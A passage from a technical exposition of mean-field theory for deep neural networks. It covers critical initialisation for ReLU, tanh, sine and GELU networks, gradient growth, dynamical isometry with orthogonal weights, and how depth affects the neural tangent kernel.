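ReLU has a single critical point instead of a line. A zero-mean Gaussian variable is positive half the time, so E[φ′²] = ½ and E[φ²] = q*/2. The recipe then gives σ_w² = 2 and σ_b² = q* − q* = 0 for any q*. Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative arguments by a slope α, increases both averages by a factor of 1 + α², so its critical point is σ_w² = 2/(1 + α²) and σ_b² = 0. For example, σ_w² is 1.92 when α = 0.2, and 1 when α = 1 and the network is linear.

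A ReLU network with σ_w² = 2 and no biases preserves whatever variance an input has in the first layer. Hayou and colleagues call this a "weak" edge of chaos because the usual definition assumes that all inputs approach the same variance q*. Without biases, multiplying the weights of a ReLU layer by a positive constant multiplies its output by the same constant and leaves all angles unchanged, so the correlation map is the same for every σ_w. The variance, however, changes by a factor of σ_w²/2 per layer, so it grows or shrinks exponentially with depth unless σ_w² = 2. Adding biases at σ_w² = 2 makes the variance grow linearly, by σ_b² per layer, and Roberts and Yaida call such networks semi-critical.

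A ReLU network with independent weights has no chaotic phase, in which nearby inputs would decorrelate. *Initializing ReLU networks in an expressive subspace of weights* (2021) shows that any two inputs become fully correlated with depth, whatever the weight and bias variances. It also finds a chaotic phase when the weights are anti-correlated.

### The LeCun, Glorot and He rules

The standard initialisation rules predate this theory, and each suits only some activation functions. LeCun's rule sets the weight variance to 1/N, where N is the number of neurons in the layer below. Glorot's (Xavier) rule sets it to 2 divided by the sum of the widths of the layers below and above, which equals 1/N if the layers are equally wide. He's (Kaiming) rule sets it to 2/N. With zero biases, the LeCun and Glorot rules therefore correspond to (1, 0) and the He rule to (2, 0).

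The He rule is exactly critical for ReLU. He and colleagues derived it by requiring only that the variance of the signal stay constant, and Hayou and colleagues point out that they did not examine correlations. According to *Dropout Universality* (2026), it is a peculiarity of ReLU that constant variance and criticality require the same weight variance. In a tanh network the He rule gives χ₁ ≈ 1.1, which is in the chaotic phase, and in a sine network it gives the SIREN setting with χ₁ = 1.2. Using LeCun or Glorot weights in a ReLU network is worse, because the variance of the signal halves in every layer and only about 10⁻¹⁵ of it is left after 50 layers.

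For tanh and sine, the LeCun and Glorot rules give the zero-signal critical point at the start of the critical line, which behaves differently from the rest of the line. PyTorch's default of σ_w² = 1/3 is far from critical for all these functions. It comes from the leaky-ReLU formula with a slope of √5, which matches no commonly used activation function.

### How quickly critical networks still lose information

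At χ₁ = 1, each layer preserves the distance between two inputs only to first order. Write ε = 1 − c for the decorrelation of two inputs, which is 0 if the layer cannot tell them apart. The correlation map has slope χ₁ and second derivative σ_w² q* E[φ″²] at c = 1, so expanding it to second order on the critical line gives

ε′ = ε − βε², with β = ½ σ_w² q* E[φ″(u)²].

The compression rate β measures how strongly the curvature of φ still draws inputs together. Taking reciprocals solves the recursion, because 1/ε grows by approximately β in each layer:

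ε_ℓ = ε₀/(1 + βε₀ℓ).

The decorrelation begins to fall noticeably after about 1/(βε₀) layers and eventually approaches 1/(βℓ), whatever its starting value. Caesar describes the result as a compression of input similarities, in which pairs that started out different end up nearly the same.

For sine, β = ½ q* tanh q*, which is 0.116 at q* = 0.5. A pair of inputs with initial correlation c = 0.9 should then reach 0.937 after 50 layers, and iterating the full correlation map gives 0.936. After 1,000 layers, pairs with initial decorrelations of ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.5 have decorrelations of 0.0080 and 0.0086, so the initial fivefold difference has shrunk to 7 per cent.

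Moving along the line towards (1, 0) slows the loss. When q* is small, β is about q*²/2 for sine and 2q*² for tanh. For tanh, β rises from 0.013 at q* = 0.1 to 0.14 at q* = 0.5 and 0.32 at q* = 1. *On the Selection of Initialization and Activation Function for Deep Neural Networks* describes this in another way.

In this 2018 paper, the ratio σ_b²/q* controls how closely the correlation map of a tanh network follows the identity. For an odd function such as tanh or sine, the ratio equals the correlation between two initially uncorrelated signals after one layer. It is 0.076 for both tanh and sine at q* = 0.5, and it falls to zero at the start of the critical line.

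ReLU does not obey this law, because its slope jumps at zero and E[φ″²] is infinite. The angle θ between two inputs gives a simpler calculation. Expanding the ReLU formula for small angles yields θ′ ≈ θ − θ²/(3π), so θ approaches 3π/ℓ. Since ε is about θ²/2, the decorrelation approaches

ε_ℓ ≈ 9π²/(2ℓ²) ≈ 44/ℓ²,

which is the rate that Hayou and colleagues proved. They also proved that the decorrelation falls only as 1/ℓ for a broad class of smoother functions, including tanh, ELU (a smooth variant of ReLU) and Swish, φ(z) = z/(1 + e^(−z)).

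The difference is already large after 50 layers. At (2, 0), ReLU pairs that started at correlations of 0.5 and 0.9 have reached 0.989 and 0.992, compared with 0.865 and 0.936 in the critical sine network with q* = 0.5. A ReLU layer reduces ε by about 0.30 ε^(3/2), which for ε < 1 is more than the reduction from a smooth layer with β below 0.30. Critical tanh networks have β below 0.30 up to a weight variance of about 2.1. At larger weight variances, they can compress dissimilar inputs faster than ReLU does, so smoothness alone does not guarantee better propagation at a given depth.

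Any kink has this effect, even in a function shaped like tanh. Hard tanh is the identity between −1 and 1 and constant outside. Its critical line follows from the same recipe, where E[φ′²] is the probability that a pre-activation lies between −1 and 1. At q* = 1, the critical point is (σ_w², σ_b²) = (1.46, 0.24), and each layer reduces ε by about 0.27 ε^(3/2), nearly as much as ReLU. If q* is small, few pre-activations reach the kinks and this reduction becomes negligible.

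### The zero-signal critical point

Most critical networks soon lose information about the length of their inputs, so Roberts and Yaida add a second condition for criticality: the slope of the length map at q*, χ_∥, must also be 1. On the critical line for sine, this slope is 1 − tanh q*. At q* = 0.5 it is 0.54, so each layer removes almost half of any small deviation from q*. For sine and tanh, both conditions hold only at (1, 0), where q* = 0.

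A steady signal of zero sounds useless, but the signal approaches zero slowly. Let φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃ be the first three derivatives of φ at zero, with φ(0) = 0. The zero-signal critical point is σ_w² = 1/φ₁² and σ_b² = 0, and expanding the length map there gives

K′ = K − AK², with A = −[φ₃/φ₁ + ¾(φ₂/φ₁)²],

where K is the variance of a single input. If A is positive, 1/K grows by about A per layer and K approaches 1/(Aℓ). A is 1 for sine and 2 for tanh. A sine network whose input has variance 1 still has a variance of about 0.02 after 50 layers, which no computer has trouble representing. At that size, sin z differs from z by about a third of a per cent for a typical pre-activation, so the later layers are nearly linear.

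Combette and colleagues proved that correlations can survive this decay. If φ₂ = 0, as for sine and tanh, covariance and variance shrink at the same rate, and their ratio converges to a value that still depends on the two inputs. The 1/(βℓ) law doesn't apply here because β falls with depth. Replacing q* with the current variance K gives β ≈ ½K² for sine, with K ≈ 1/ℓ, and β ≈ 2K² for tanh, with K ≈ 1/(2ℓ), so β ≈ 1/(2ℓ²) for both. The sum over all layers is only π²/12 ≈ 0.82, so even infinitely many layers compress the inputs by a limited amount.

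A second effect of the same size works in the opposite direction. Elsewhere on the line, the shared biases pull the two signals together slightly. At (1, 0) there are no biases, and the correlation c between two inputs of equal length has a net change of about −c(1 − c²)/(6ℓ²) per layer. The inputs therefore move slightly apart, and the total movement is again finite. In an infinitely wide sine network with input variance 1, a correlation of 0.5 falls to 0.414 at infinite depth, and one of 0.9 falls to 0.855. The network can still distinguish the inputs in each pair, whereas at q* = 0.5 both correlations would have gone to 1.

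Input size matters here, unlike elsewhere on the line. Combette and colleagues solved the sine recursion numerically for various input lengths. Small inputs kept their correlations almost exactly. As the inputs grew, the final correlation fell towards zero for a widening range of starting correlations, and inputs of unequal length lost correlation even if they pointed in the same direction. An initialisation at (1, 0) needs suitably scaled data as well as the right variances.

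If φ₂ is not zero, correlations do not survive. The leading change per layer, for inputs of equal length, is then

c′ − c ≈ (φ₂/2φ₁)² K (1 − c)(1 − 2c).

Because K falls only as 1/ℓ, these changes add up without limit until c reaches ½ or 1, where they vanish. Combette and colleagues give both values and describe the outcome as inputs collapsing onto the same output. The signs in the formula, however, imply that distinct inputs end at a correlation of ½, since correlations below ½ rise and those between ½ and 1 fall. The information is lost either way because every pair ends at the same correlation.

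To test the theory, they passed points on a torus through sine networks with 512 neurons per layer and tracked groups of pairs with starting correlations near −0.5, 0 and 0.5. At (1, 0), the group averages stayed close to the predicted curves. With Gaussian weights, the relative deviations of individual pairs grew as √(ℓ/N). With orthogonal weights, which are random rotations that preserve the length of every vector, the deviations stayed near 1/√N at every depth. Adding ½ sin² z to the activation function, which makes φ₂ = 1, removed the dependence on the starting correlation, as predicted.

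### Is it the only point that works?

Combette and colleagues conclude that only this point lets correlations propagate to infinite depth in practice. The conclusion holds under their assumptions, which are that the network is fully connected, the activation function is bounded and smooth, and width goes to infinity before depth. The only other initialisations that preserve correlations in exact arithmetic are in the vanishing-variance phase. In a simulation in that phase with σ_w² = 1/3, rounding destroyed the correlations after a few dozen layers.

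The result matters less in practice because real networks have finite depth. A network with L layers needs only βε₀L to be small. In the sine network with q* = 0.1, β is 0.005, and 100 layers reduce a decorrelation of 0.5 to about 0.4. This loss is small, and the variance does not decay. The preservation of correlations thus improves gradually along the line, with (1, 0) as the limit. It improves because the layers become more linear, but linear layers add nothing to the functions a network can represent. Caesar examines this tradeoff in networks of finite width and finds that they can keep some nonlinearity without losing information.

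Combette and colleagues then derive the gradients and the NTK at this point. These results depend on the same slow decay of the variance.

### Swish, GELU and sigmoid

The sign of A divides smooth activation functions into classes. Roberts and Yaida call these universality classes, a term from physics for groups of systems that behave alike at a critical point whatever their microscopic details. Sine and tanh have A > 0 and belong to the K* = 0 class, in which the variance decays as 1/ℓ. ReLU, leaky ReLU and linear networks form the scale-invariant class, in which the variance stays constant.

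GELU multiplies z by the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Like Swish, it looks like a ReLU with a rounded corner and a shallow dip below zero. A is negative for both functions (−¾ for Swish and about −1.9 for GELU), so at σ_w² = 1/φ₁² = 4 and zero bias a small signal grows instead of decaying. Both conditions for criticality hold only at a larger signal. For GELU this is q* = (3 + √17)/2 ≈ 3.56, where the recipe gives σ_w² ≈ 1.98 and σ_b² ≈ 0.17, close to ReLU's (2, 0). Roberts and Yaida call this class half-stable because signals slightly above q* return to it, while those slightly below drift away, in GELU's case to another fixed point near 3.2.

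From this, Roberts and Yaida judge Swish and GELU inferior to ReLU and recommend tanh to anyone who wants a smooth function. Hayou and colleagues take nearly the opposite view, arguing that smooth versions of ReLU do better in deep networks partly because inputs merge more slowly, at a rate of 1/ℓ. The first assessment is based on the stability of the signal's variance and the second on the rate at which inputs merge. The instability has little effect in practice. At the fixed point near 3.2, χ₁ is still about 0.996, which corresponds to a depth scale of roughly 260 layers, so the instability is a weak argument against GELU in plain networks of ordinary depth.

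For the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), Roberts and Yaida find no critical initialisation. Their two conditions agree only at q* = 0, where criticality would require an impossible bias variance of −4. The condition χ₁ = 1 alone has solutions, but only from a weight variance of about 100, far above the values used in practice. The problem arises because the sigmoid equals ½ at zero, so every neuron sends this constant to the next layer, where it acts like a large shared bias and makes all inputs look alike.

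### Mixing tanh and Swish in one network

Since A is positive for tanh and negative for Swish, a suitable mixture might have A = 0 and hold the variance constant, as ReLU does, without a kink. Lesser and Chowdhury (2026), in *Competing nonlinearities, criticality, and order-to-chaos transition in deep networks*, built such networks by assigning each neuron one of the two functions at random and keeping the assignment throughout training. In a wide layer, E[φ²] is then simply the weighted average of the two separate values. To second order these are K − 2K² for tanh and K/4 + 3K²/16 for Swish. If p is the share of Swish neurons, the K² terms cancel when

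−2(1 − p) + 3p/16 = 0, or p = 32/35 ≈ 0.91.

A mixture of ReLU with tanh or Swish has no such balance point, because ReLU contributes no K² term to cancel the other function's.

The prediction holds for small signals, but larger signals need less Swish. In simulations with 500 neurons per layer and input variance 1, Lesser and Chowdhury found that the variance stayed level over 20 layers at p ≈ 0.83, decayed when p was lower, and grew when it was higher.

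They describe the balanced network as critical in both senses, with χ_∥ and χ₁ equal to 1. Expanding χ₁ in the same way shows that this is only approximately true. E[φ′²] is 1 − 2K for tanh and ¼ + K/4 for Swish, so the terms in K cancel at p = 8/9 ≈ 0.89, whereas the variance is constant at p = 32/35 ≈ 0.91. At 32/35, χ₁ is about 1 + 2K/11, so the network is slightly chaotic and the correlation of every pair drifts exponentially towards ½, as the nonzero φ₂ of Swish would suggest. This fits their measurement with an input variance of 0.05, in which the growth rate of small distances changed sign at p ≈ 0.89. They interpret this value as approaching 0.91, but it is almost exactly 8/9. The mixture therefore preserves the size of a signal, as ReLU does, but preserves the correlation between two signals only over a limited depth.

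Their training experiments did not test networks that deep. Averaged over 100 random seeds, networks with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), did best at an intermediate p. The best p was close to 0.83 for the digits and further from it for the clothing. Another test used networks with four hidden layers and clothing images with half the training labels randomly reassigned. Mixtures near the balance point reached their best test accuracy sooner than networks dominated by Swish, and held it longer than those dominated by tanh, which memorised the false labels fastest.

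These results suggest that mixing activation functions can help, but criticality may not be the reason. Lesser and Chowdhury estimate that the depth at which the exact share p begins to matter grows as 1/|p − p_c|, where p_c is the balanced share. A network much shallower than that is effectively critical at any p. With two hidden layers, a benefit from having two kinds of neurons would look the same as a benefit from balancing their variances.

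## How gradients grow or shrink with depth

Backpropagation computes gradients by carrying the error at the output back to the early layers. The growth factor χ₁ also sets the average size of this backward signal, so the critical line separates vanishing gradients from exploding ones. A deep network on the line can still train slowly, because backpropagation can amplify the signal much more in some directions than in others while its average size stays stable.

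### The backward recursion

Write δ_i^(ℓ) for the derivative of the output f with respect to the pre-activation z_i^(ℓ). The chain rule expresses it through the layer above:

δ_i^(ℓ) = φ′(z_i^(ℓ)) (σ_w/√N) Σ_j ω_ji δ_j^(ℓ+1).

Square both sides and average over the random weights. If the weights ω_ji are independent of the derivatives δ_j^(ℓ+1), products of two different weights average to zero. That leaves N squared terms, each with a factor σ_w²/N. Once the signal has settled at q*, the result is

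E[(δ^(ℓ))²] = σ_w² E[φ′(u)²] E[(δ^(ℓ+1))²] = χ₁ E[(δ^(ℓ+1))²].

The derivative of f with respect to a weight is proportional to δ times an activation from the layer below. Since settled activations have the same typical size in every layer, the mean squared weight gradient also changes by a factor of χ₁ with each layer back from the output.

Over 100 layers, χ₁ = 0.95 reduces the mean squared gradient to 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006 of its value at the output, so a typical gradient in the first layer is about 8 per cent as large as one in the last. At χ₁ = 1 the two are equal. At χ₁ = 1.05 the mean square grows 132-fold and the typical gradient 11-fold. Over 1,000 layers, the mean square is multiplied by about 5 × 10⁻²³ at χ₁ = 0.95 and 2 × 10²¹ at χ₁ = 1.05. Plain gradient descent uses one learning rate for all layers, and no single rate suits gradients that differ this much. In the ordered phase, the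 weights in the first layers hardly change while those in the last layers train. In the chaotic phase, a rate low enough for the first layers is far too low for the last.

Schoenholz and colleagues measured gradients in random tanh networks with 240 layers of 300 neurons, using images of handwritten digits. The squared gradients changed exponentially with depth over many orders of magnitude, and the fitted rates agreed with ln χ₁ except near the critical line. Schoenholz and colleagues attribute the disagreement there to the networks' finite width.

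They also considered the gradients of two different inputs, which a training step adds together. The covariance of these gradients is multiplied at each layer by σ_w² E[φ′(u)φ′(v)], the same factor that governs the forward convergence of correlations. In the chaotic sine network at (2, 0), this factor is 0.902, while the squared size of each gradient is multiplied by 1.203. The correlation between the two gradients therefore falls by a quarter per layer and is below 0.06 ten layers from the output. Because the exploding gradients of different examples are nearly uncorrelated, a training step that helps one example does little for another.

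### Treating forward and backward weights as independent

The derivation assumed that the weights ω_ji are independent of the derivatives δ_j^(ℓ+1), even though δ_j^(ℓ+1) contains the slope φ′(z_j^(ℓ+1)) and z_j^(ℓ+1) depends on those same weights. Schoenholz and colleagues treated the backward weights as a fresh random copy and relied on simulations to support this step. Later work calls it the gradient independence assumption.

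The assumption can fail. *Scaling Limits of Wide Neural Networks with Weight Sharing* (2019) gives the example of a network with one hidden layer, the activation function φ(z) = z²/2 and an output that sums its neurons. Its gradient with respect to the input x is WᵀWx, where W is the weight matrix. If Wᵀ were independent of W, every component of this gradient would average to zero. But component i contains the term Σ_j W_ji² x_i, and for a square matrix with weight variance 1/N the sum is close to 1. The gradient is therefore approximately x plus noise of the same length, and its mean square is twice the predicted value.

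Yang (2020), in *Tensor Programs II*, proved that the assumption still gives the correct infinite-width NTK if the output weights have mean zero, are independent of all other parameters and appear nowhere else in the network. Every path that connects a weight matrix to its own transpose then passes through the output weights. In the example, a random weighted sum at the output would multiply each W_ji² by an output weight, and these contributions would cancel on average. The fully connected networks considered so far meet these conditions. The proof also covers convolutional networks, recurrent networks and networks with attention, because it applies to any computation built from matrix multiplications and functions applied to each coordinate.

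This result takes the width to infinity at fixed depth. According to *Neural Tangent Kernel Beyond the Infinite-Width Limit* (2022), if depth and width grow in proportion, the assumption still gives the right average for the growth of squared gradients. But the assumption gives the wrong average for the product of gradient growth and signal growth, and the error does not vanish in the limit.

### Why a stable average is not enough

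The end-to-end Jacobian J is the matrix of derivatives of the last layer's pre-activations with respect to the first layer's. It is a product of L matrices, one per layer, and each is the product of a weight matrix and a diagonal matrix of slopes φ′(z_i). Backpropagation multiplies an error vector by the transpose of J. The singular values s of J are the factors by which J stretches or shrinks a set of perpendicular directions, and the mean of s² is χ₁^L.

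At χ₁ = 1 this mean is 1, which ensures only that a randomly chosen error vector keeps its length on average. A matrix that multiplies one direction in a hundred by 10 and maps the other 99 to zero also has a mean s² of 1. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, therefore proposed a stricter requirement, dynamical isometry, under which as many singular values as possible should lie in a small range around a constant of order 1. Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2017), in *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry*, required all of them to be close to 1, so that error vectors approximately keep their lengths and the angles between them.

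Gaussian weights violate this requirement more with each added layer, even in a linear network. For a random vector v of length 1, the mean of s² is the average squared length of Jv, and the mean of s⁴ is the average squared length of JᵀJv. For a single Gaussian matrix W with σ_w = 1, the calculation in the example above gives WᵀWv ≈ v + g, where g is a random noise vector of the same length as v. So the mean of s⁴ is 1 + 1 = 2, and the variance of s² is 2 − 1 = 1.

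Now place W on top of lower layers whose product is B, so that J = WB. Then

JᵀJv = BᵀWᵀWBv ≈ BᵀBv + Bᵀg.

The first term is what the lower layers produce alone. The second term has an average squared length of 1 and points in an unrelated direction, so each layer adds 1 to the mean of s⁴. After L layers, s² still has mean 1, but its variance is L. Pennington and colleagues also found that the largest s² is about eL, so the largest singular value in a linear network with 100 layers is about 16.5. Most of the others are close to zero, as Saxe and colleagues saw when they multiplied random matrices on a computer.

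Slopes that vary from neuron to neuron spread the singular values in the same way. At criticality,

variance of s² = L(a + b), with b = E[φ′(u)⁴]/E[φ′(u)²]² − 1,

where a is the contribution of the weights, 1 for Gaussian matrices, and b is the relative variance of the squared slopes. Pennington and colleagues obtained the entire distribution of s with free probability, a theory of large random matrices whose directions are unrelated. They had to assume that the weights and slopes are unrelated in this sense, although the slopes depend on the weights. Yang (2020), in *Tensor Programs III*, later proved this for wide networks with Gaussian weights.

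### What orthogonal weights remove

To obtain a random orthogonal matrix, one can draw a Gaussian matrix and make its columns perpendicular and of length 1. Such a matrix preserves lengths, so multiplying it by σ_w makes all its singular values equal to σ_w. The weights then no longer contribute to the spread, and a = 0. In a linear network the slopes don't vary either, so when σ_w = 1 the product of the layers is orthogonal and the isometry is exact at any depth.

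Saxe and colleagues tested how this affects training, using linear networks 1,000 neurons wide and up to 100 layers deep on handwritten digits. They tuned the learning rate separately for each depth. With independent random weights scaled to preserve the average length of gradients, deeper networks took longer to train, but with orthogonal weights the number of steps did not depend on depth. The difference was modest at around six layers, a common depth in applications at the time. Because the networks were linear, the experiment isolates the effect of depth on optimisation.

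In a nonlinear network, the singular values also depend on the slopes of the activation function. For ReLU, half of the slopes are 0 and half are 1, regardless of the size of the signal. At least half of the singular values are therefore exactly zero after a single layer, for any choice of weights. Because E[φ′⁴] and E[φ′²] both equal ½, b is 1, and the variance of s² is L with orthogonal weights and 2L with Gaussian weights.

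Hard tanh also has slopes of 0 and 1, but the proportion of each depends on the steady signal q*. If p is the share of neurons in the linear range, then b = (1 − p)/p, which approaches zero as q* shrinks. Pennington and colleagues conclude that isometry can extend to depth L if p is about 1 − 1/L. For 100 layers, this means p = 0.99 and q* ≈ 0.15. The largest singular value is then about 1.65, compared with 16.4 for a ReLU network with orthogonal weights.

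For tanh, b is about 8q*² when q* is small, and for sine it is about 2q*². In both cases, b is four times the compression rate β. Moving along the critical line towards (1, 0) therefore keeps the singular values closer together and slows the loss of correlations.

Pennington and colleagues trained three kinds of critical networks, each with 200 layers of 400 neurons, on CIFAR-10. The table gives the variance of s² that the formula above predicts for each kind.

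| Setting | Gaussian weights | Orthogonal weights |
|---|---|---|
| tanh, σ_w² = 1.05 | about 200 | about 0.9 |
| tanh, σ_w² = 2 | about 300 | about 100 |
| ReLU, σ_w² = 2 | 400 | 200 |

Orthogonal weights clearly changed learning speed only in the first setting, where they reduce the variance most. The orthogonal network in that setting learned several orders of magnitude faster than the ReLU networks. The ranking was the same with four optimisers, each with a tuned learning rate.

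The comparison with ReLU does not isolate the effect of isometry, because tanh networks with a small steady signal also preserve correlations better. Comparing Gaussian and orthogonal weights at the same variances is more informative, because both have the same NNGP kernel at infinite width. But isometry is still not the only difference, since in networks with half as many layers as neurons per layer, orthogonal weights also reduce the random deviations of correlations from their infinite-width values.

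Two further measurements show limits to the benefits of perfect isometry. In orthogonal tanh networks, the number of steps needed to reach 25 per cent accuracy still grew with depth, as √L. A small but nonzero q*, rather than the smallest, preserved isometry longest during training and gave the fastest learning and the highest test accuracy.

### A convolutional network with 10,000 layers

Xiao, Bahri and colleagues (2018) showed in *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs* that convolutional networks have the same critical line as fully connected networks. Each layer of a convolutional network applies the same small set of weights, the kernel, at every position in an image. The number of channels, which are the separate values a layer holds at each position, plays the role of width.

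A 3 × 3 convolutional kernel whose weights all have equal variance averages the covariances of neighbouring positions at every layer. Patterns that vary across the image therefore fade at rates that depend on their spatial frequency, and only spatially uniform information survives at great depth, even on the critical line. Delta-Orthogonal initialisation avoids this by placing a random orthogonal matrix at the centre of the kernel and zeros everywhere else. The deep layers initially do not mix neighbouring positions, but training can change the zeros.

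The networks began with three convolutional layers that reduced the images to 7 × 7 or 8 × 8 positions. Up to 10,000 layers with tanh activations followed, then an average over positions and a linear readout. The networks had no normalisation and no residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. The deepest network reached a test accuracy of 99 per cent on handwritten digits and 82 per cent on CIFAR-10. Between 1,250 and 10,000 layers, the number of passes through the data needed for training did not depend on depth.

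A 4,000-layer network with orthogonal weights exceeded 60 per cent accuracy on the digits after one pass through the data and reached 95 per cent after 10,000 steps. With Gaussian weights of the same variance, the network was still below 60 per cent after 90,000 steps.

These results show that very deep plain networks can be trained, but not that the depth is useful, since test accuracy stopped improving after tens or hundreds of layers. A network with only 50 layers, which kept the images at full resolution, reached 89.9 per cent on CIFAR-10, matching the best tanh result the authors could find. The deepest networks had to downsample early to be practical to train, so part of the accuracy gap is due to resolution.

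Isometry does not guarantee good generalisation either. Xiao and colleagues also trained networks whose orthogonal kernels spread their weights over all nine positions. These networks fitted the training data perfectly even with thousands of layers, but their test accuracy fell with depth. It was about 70 per cent at 2,048 layers, and the deepest network, with 8,192 layers, did only marginally better than a fully connected one. Both kinds of kernel transmit gradients well, but only the Delta-Orthogonal kind also preserves the spatial patterns that distinguish one image from another.

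The experiment is also far from the limit the theory assumes. Its network has 10,000 layers and 128 channels, so its depth is about 78 times its width, whereas the derivation takes width to infinity first.

### Gradients at the zero-signal critical point

Isometry improves as q* shrinks, but Combette and colleagues proved that it fails at (1, 0), where q* = 0, even with orthogonal weights. Pennington and colleagues had set the signal to q* in every layer, which gave the slopes the same distribution throughout the network. This is reasonable if the signal settles within a few layers, but at (1, 0) it approaches zero only as 1/(Aℓ). Setting it to zero there would make every slope equal to φ′(0), as if the network were linear.

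The slopes are therefore slightly too small in every layer. For an activation function with φ₂ = 0, such as tanh or sine, layer ℓ multiplies the mean squared gradient by about 1 − AK^(ℓ) ≈ 1 − 1/ℓ. The product of these factors collapses,

(1/2) × (2/3) × (3/4) × … × ((L−1)/L) = 1/L,

so the mean of s² falls in proportion to 1/L. In a sine network whose input has variance 1, it is about 0.015 after 100 layers and 0.0015 after 1,000.

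Combette and colleagues compared the standard deviation of s² with its mean. With Gaussian weights, the ratio grows as √L because every layer still adds a = 1 to the relative variance. With orthogonal weights, only the slopes contribute. For sine, b is about 2/ℓ² in layer ℓ, so its sum over all layers is finite. In the example, the ratio at 100 layers is about 10 for Gaussian weights and about 1 for orthogonal weights, and the latter stays near 1 at greater depths. With orthogonal weights, all directions still shrink, but by comparable amounts.

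Measurements on untrained sine networks, 256 neurons wide and 256 layers deep, agreed with these rates. The mean fell as 1/ℓ, and the standard deviation fell as 1/ℓ for orthogonal weights and 1/√ℓ for Gaussian ones. At depths beyond the width, the infinite-width prediction remained accurate only with orthogonal weights.

An activation function with φ₃ = −φ₂²/φ₁, such as sin z + ½ sin² z, stops the average size of the gradients from decaying but does not preserve the correlations between inputs. At this critical point, a network in this class can preserve only one of the two.

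The earlier analysis remains valid elsewhere on the critical line, but the signal settles more slowly as q* approaches zero. In the tanh network with σ_w² = 1.05, a deviation from q* takes about 20 layers to shrink by a factor of e. If an input starts well above q*, the gradient therefore loses some size while the signal settles, unless one rescales the data to match q*. Once the signal is at a fixed q* > 0, the mean of s² stays constant with depth, but its variance grows in proportion to L even with orthogonal weights. Making q* small enough and matching the input to it therefore gives isometry up to a chosen depth, but a nonlinear tanh or sine network cannot keep it at unlimited depth.

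### Does the 1/L decay harm training?

A decay of 1/L is mild compared with an exponential one, and it does less damage than the Jacobian alone suggests. The gradient of a weight is the product of a backward signal and a forward activation. At the zero-signal point, the mean square of the backward signal in layer ℓ is about ℓ/L of its value at the output. The mean square of the activations is about 1/(Aℓ). Their product is

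(ℓ/L) × 1/(Aℓ) = 1/(AL),

which is the same in every layer. Early layers receive weaker error signals but have larger activations, and the two effects cancel. All layers therefore learn at similar speeds, and since there are L of them, their combined effect on the output does not shrink with depth. This cancellation is why Combette and colleagues find that the failure of isometry need not spoil the NTK.

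The spread of the singular values can still be harmful, depending on the number of outputs. With n_out outputs, the ratio of standard deviation to mean for Gaussian weights is about √(n_out L/N). This ratio is large when there are as many outputs as neurons in a layer, which is roughly the case in language models. For a classifier with ten classes, it goes to zero as the width grows at fixed depth, and in that limit Gaussian weights should control the NTK as well as orthogonal weights do. Pennington and colleagues' 200-layer networks were far from this limit, since ten outputs and a width of 400 give a ratio of about √5 ≈ 2.2. The faster learning they observed with orthogonal weights is therefore probably an effect of finite width.

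## What depth does to the neural tangent kernel

The NTK combines the forward signal with the backward one. Unrolling its recursion turns it into a sum over layers,

Θ^(L)(x, x′) = Σ_ℓ K^(ℓ)(x, x′) × M′(c^(ℓ)) × M′(c^(ℓ+1)) × … × M′(c^(L−1)),

where M′(c) = σ_w² E[φ′(u)φ′(v)] is the slope of the correlation map. The term for layer ℓ is what that layer's own weights and biases contribute to learning. K^(ℓ) measures how similar the two inputs look when they reach the layer, and the slopes measure how far the two gradients still agree when they get back to it.

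For an input paired with itself, every slope equals χ₁, so the last layers dominate the sum in the ordered phase and the first layers dominate in the chaotic phase. On the critical line, all layers contribute equally.

### Two numbers per layer

Xiao and colleagues worked out the large-depth behaviour of this sum. They scale every input so that its variance is q* from the start. Write p_ℓ for a diagonal entry of the NTK at layer ℓ (an input with itself) and r_ℓ for an off-diagonal entry (two different inputs). Then

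p_(ℓ+1) = q* + χ₁ p_ℓ and r_(ℓ+1) = q* c_(ℓ+1) + M′(c_ℓ) r_ℓ,

starting from p₁ = q* and r₁ = q* c₁.

Suppose that all pairs among the m training inputs have the same correlation. The kernel matrix then has p on the diagonal and r everywhere else, and only two distinct eigenvalues:

λ_max = p + (m − 1) r and λ_bulk = p − r.

The first eigenvalue belongs to the vector of ones, which shifts all outputs together, and the second to every vector whose entries sum to zero. Real inputs have unequal correlations, but these approach a common value as layers are added, so the simplification becomes more accurate.

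Suppose there are twelve training inputs, six labelled 1 and six labelled −1, whose first-layer correlations with each other are all 0.5. A test input has correlation 0.9 with one of the inputs labelled 1 and 0.5 with the other eleven. Because the labels sum to zero, the mean predictor gives the test input the value (r′ − r)/(p − r), where r′ is the NTK entry for the pair with correlation 0.9. With a single layer, the condition number is 13 and the prediction is 0.80. The table shows the results of iterating the two recursions for the three sine networks introduced earlier.

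| Setting (σ_w², σ_b²) | Layers | p | r | Condition number | Test prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordered (1, 0.1) | 10 | 1.32 | 1.18 | 99 | 0.78 |
| ordered (1, 0.1) | 50 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 2.4 million | 0.78 |
| critical (1.462, 0.038) | 10 | 5.0 | 2.19 | 10.3 | 0.69 |
| critical (1.462, 0.038) | 50 | 25 | 9.1 | 7.9 | 0.43 |
| chaotic (2, 0) | 10 | 21 | 1.99 | 2.3 | 0.39 |
| chaotic (2, 0) | 50 | 40,700 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.00002 |

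Depth ruins the ordered network's conditioning and leaves its prediction alone. In the chaotic network it does the reverse.

### Wide and narrow bumps

Xiao and colleagues use a much simpler kernel, the radial basis function (RBF) kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖²/h), which fails in the same two ways. It places a Gaussian bump around each training input, with a width set by the bandwidth h.

Let h = 2^ℓ, so that the bumps widen with ℓ. Every entry of the kernel matrix approaches 1, since exp(−‖x − x′‖²/h) ≈ 1 − 2^(−ℓ)‖x − x′‖². The largest eigenvalue approaches m while the others shrink at least as fast as 2^(−ℓ), so the condition number grows at least as fast as 2^ℓ. The predictions nevertheless remain sensible. With two training inputs x₁ and x₂, labelled 1 and −1, the small factor 2^(−ℓ) cancels and the prediction tends to

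(‖x − x₂‖² − ‖x − x₁‖²)/‖x₁ − x₂‖²,

which is the linear function that equals 1 at x₁ and −1 at x₂.

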